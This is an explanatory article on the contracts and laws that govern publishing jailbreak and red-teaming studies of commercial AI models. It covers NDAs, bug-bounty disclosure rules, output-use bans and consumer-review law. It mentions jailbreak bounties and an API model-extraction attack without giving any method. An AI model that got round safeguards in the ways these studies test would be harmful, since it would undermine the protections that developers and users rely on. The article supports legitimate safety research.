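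Even with permission to publish, the team would still need permission to test. OpenAI also says it may want to take "appropriate actions to protect our users" after publications on security or misuse. That could mean repairing the flaw, but OpenAI doesn't rule out closing the account.

The policy also includes an instruction not to share content that violates OpenAI's content policy or may offend others. This instruction is in the section on social media and livestreams, and research has its own section, so it may not apply to a paper. The team could avoid the issue by reporting scores and describing the forbidden replies without quoting them.

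OpenAI seems to have written much of this policy several years ago, since its sample wording for authors still refers to GPT-3. Even so, OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) made it part of the contract with business customers, and the current consumer terms still require people to follow it. The team could reasonably cite the policy when asking for permission, but shouldn't assume that it overrides the newer ban.

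OpenAI asks researchers who find a safety or security problem to report it immediately through its vulnerability disclosure program. Reporting can bring another restriction on publication. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it required participants to keep a vulnerability's details confidential until its security team authorised their release. It aimed to give authorisation within 90 days, but researchers still could not publish after that if they had not received it.

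### What invited testers promise to keep secret

Invited testers often sign a nondisclosure agreement before they get access. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get a model to answer ten forbidden questions. Participants had to keep their prompts, the model's replies, their findings and their communications confidential. The public may therefore never learn how the safeguards failed, although secrecy is easy to defend on this subject.

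A developer may also want to review the tester's report. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said its other published reports had not required such approval. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed an unwelcome finding, but readers cannot compare the published report with the draft.

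Confidentiality terms can also hide who paid for a test. Epoch AI, a research group, built a set of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. OpenAI reported a record score on FrontierMath when it announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch revealed the funding only around that time, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

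Earlier cases involve less formal pressure. In 2024 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities extracted part of OpenAI's and Google's models through the companies' APIs. They published the attack but withheld one measurement of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal size at OpenAI's request. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who helped test GPT-4 before its release, says OpenAI removed him from its red team in 2022 after he took safety concerns to a member of its board. By his account, OpenAI believed he had discussed the model with outsiders.

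None of these developers is known to have blocked a finished jailbreak study, but a blocked study would be hard to find because the researchers might be unable to talk about it. The known effects are smaller, such as a delayed disclosure or a missing number. In other industries, some of the companies that gave Gamero-Garrido and colleagues permission to test wanted editorial control.

### Releasing the replies as data

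The university team may want to publish its 10,000 prompts and replies so that others can check how it scored them. Developers generally don't claim to own a model's outputs, but most restrict what customers do with them. OpenAI, for example, forbids consumers from using output to develop competing models, and its services agreement has a similar rule for businesses.

A research team that publishes a model's replies probably doesn't breach a ban on using them to train a rival model, because publishing a dataset isn't training. Someone else could still download the replies and train a rival model on them. As Henderson and Lemley note, OpenAI's terms don't bind people who never accepted them, but many AI researchers have accepted them and would have to be more careful.

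The wording differs a good deal between companies. Microsoft's 2024 services agreement barred people from using data from its AI services to "create, train or improve (directly or indirectly) any other AI service". A jailbreak dataset is useful largely because other developers can use it to improve their safeguards, which arguably counts as indirectly improving another AI service. Meta forbade people to use Llama 2's outputs to improve any other large language model, but dropped that restriction with Llama 3.1.

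In 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a small model trained on replies from an OpenAI model. They prohibited commercial use, citing OpenAI's ban on competing models as one reason. But Henderson and Lemley describe many datasets and models built from other companies' outputs despite the terms.

The team faces a more immediate difficulty if it uses OpenAI outputs to train a classifier that decides which replies contain forbidden material. OpenAI's 2023 business terms allowed customers to train classifiers on outputs only if they didn't distribute the classifiers. The current services agreement also has a "Permitted Exception", and the team would need to check whether its definition keeps that condition. If it does, the team could use its classifier to score the study but might not be able to release it, which would make the scores harder to reproduce. The team could argue that a small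 scoring tool doesn't compete with OpenAI, but OpenAI offers a moderation tool that also detects harmful text, so this argument might fail. The team could avoid the question by training the classifier on human-written replies or on outputs from a permissively licensed model.

A competing-model clause can also make it harder for one AI company to test another's product. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaching its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Both companies therefore accepted that rivals should be able to run such tests, although the clause doesn't guarantee them access.

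### What US law protects

In 2003, New York's attorney general won the best-known case against a benchmark ban. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, had told customers on its disks and website that they couldn't publish benchmark results or reviews without its consent. In 1999, it had cited this rule when demanding that the magazine *Network World* retract an unfavourable review of its firewall. A New York trial court found the wording deceptive. The company had called its restrictions "rules and regulations", which might lead customers to think that the law imposed them. The restrictions also weren't in the license agreement, which claimed to contain all the terms.

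The court stopped Network Associates from using that language, but it didn't decide that benchmark bans are always illegal. The decision would help the university team little if a developer had put a clear ban in the API agreement, and more if the ban appeared only on a web page outside the contract. Even then, other courts don't have to follow a trial court's decision. The attorney general brought the case, so the team might also need a state official to take up the matter.

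The Consumer Review Fairness Act, a federal law from 2016, is broader. It voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews of a product or penalise them for doing so. It covers a "performance assessment" as well as an ordinary review, and a jailbreak rate fits that description quite well. The Federal Trade Commission and state officials enforce the Act. A researcher can't sue for damages under it, but she should be able to argue in her defence that the term is void.

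The act protects individuals who accepted a contract without a real opportunity to negotiate it. If a university holds the API account under business terms, the customer is an organisation and the act probably doesn't apply. A doctoral student who tests a model from a personal account has a much better argument that the act applies.

Even the student would have only partial protection. The act leaves legal duties of confidentiality in place, so it wouldn't release an invited tester from a nondisclosure agreement. It also lets companies forbid people to disclose trade secrets, unlawful content and damaging computer code. The student could publish a success rate for malware requests, but perhaps not the malware. The act also doesn't require a developer to tolerate the test, so the developer could take no action against the paper but still close the student's account for bypassing its safeguards.

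### Why developers want a say

Developers have good reasons to insist on secrecy before a release. A tester may learn the launch date, the features and details of how the model works, which would interest a competitor. The model may also change before launch, so an early jailbreak rate could be out of date by then. These reasons mostly disappear after release, except where the developer still keeps technical details secret.

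Researchers have good reason to delay publishing a flaw that has not been fixed. But a developer may never block every variant of a jailbreak, so a promise to wait for a fix could keep the team silent indefinitely. A set deadline gives the developer time to act without letting it prevent publication.

Published tests can also mislead. A team that overlooked OpenAI's rerouting of flagged requests, for instance, could publish a score for the wrong model. A developer that sees a draft can catch this kind of mistake, and it doesn't need a veto because the team can correct the error or print the developer's objection beside the result. Snowflake, for example, answered Databricks' benchmark without having a veto over it.

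### What to read and what to negotiate

A team should search the main agreement for the words "benchmark", "confidential", "publish" and "compete" before signing up. It should then search the service terms, which at OpenAI can override the main agreement, and any terms for previews. A team that uses a cloud reseller should read the reseller's terms as well as the developer's. If it plans to report flaws through a bounty, it should read the bounty's disclosure rules first, because submitting a report may mean giving up control over publication.

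The team probably can't negotiate terms it accepts by clicking a button. It has a better chance with a program agreement, or with an API contract its university signs for many users. The most important change would be to replace the developer's right to approve the paper with a right to comment on it within, say, 30 days. If a flaw hasn't been fixed by then, the team could offer to delay publication until a fixed later date.

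It should also narrow the definition of confidential information to cover what the developer tells the team, such as unreleased features, but not the team's own success rates once the model is public. The team should reserve the right to name the exact model and version, to show its evidence to co-authors and reviewers, and to disclose who paid for the study and whether the developer reviewed it. Epoch's experience shows why the contract should include that last right from the start.

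The team could ask the developer to confirm in writing that the team may release the prompts, replies and scoring classifier for safety research. If the developer objects to a public release, the team could share the dangerous material only with researchers it has vetted. On AWS, the team would also need a waiver of the replication rule to withhold the working prompts from the paper.

A research team that can't negotiate terms alone may do better by objecting with others. In late 2023, Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and that cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Researchers objected that this would deter tests of whether image generators copy protected work. Henderson and Lemley report that Midjourney then removed the sentence.
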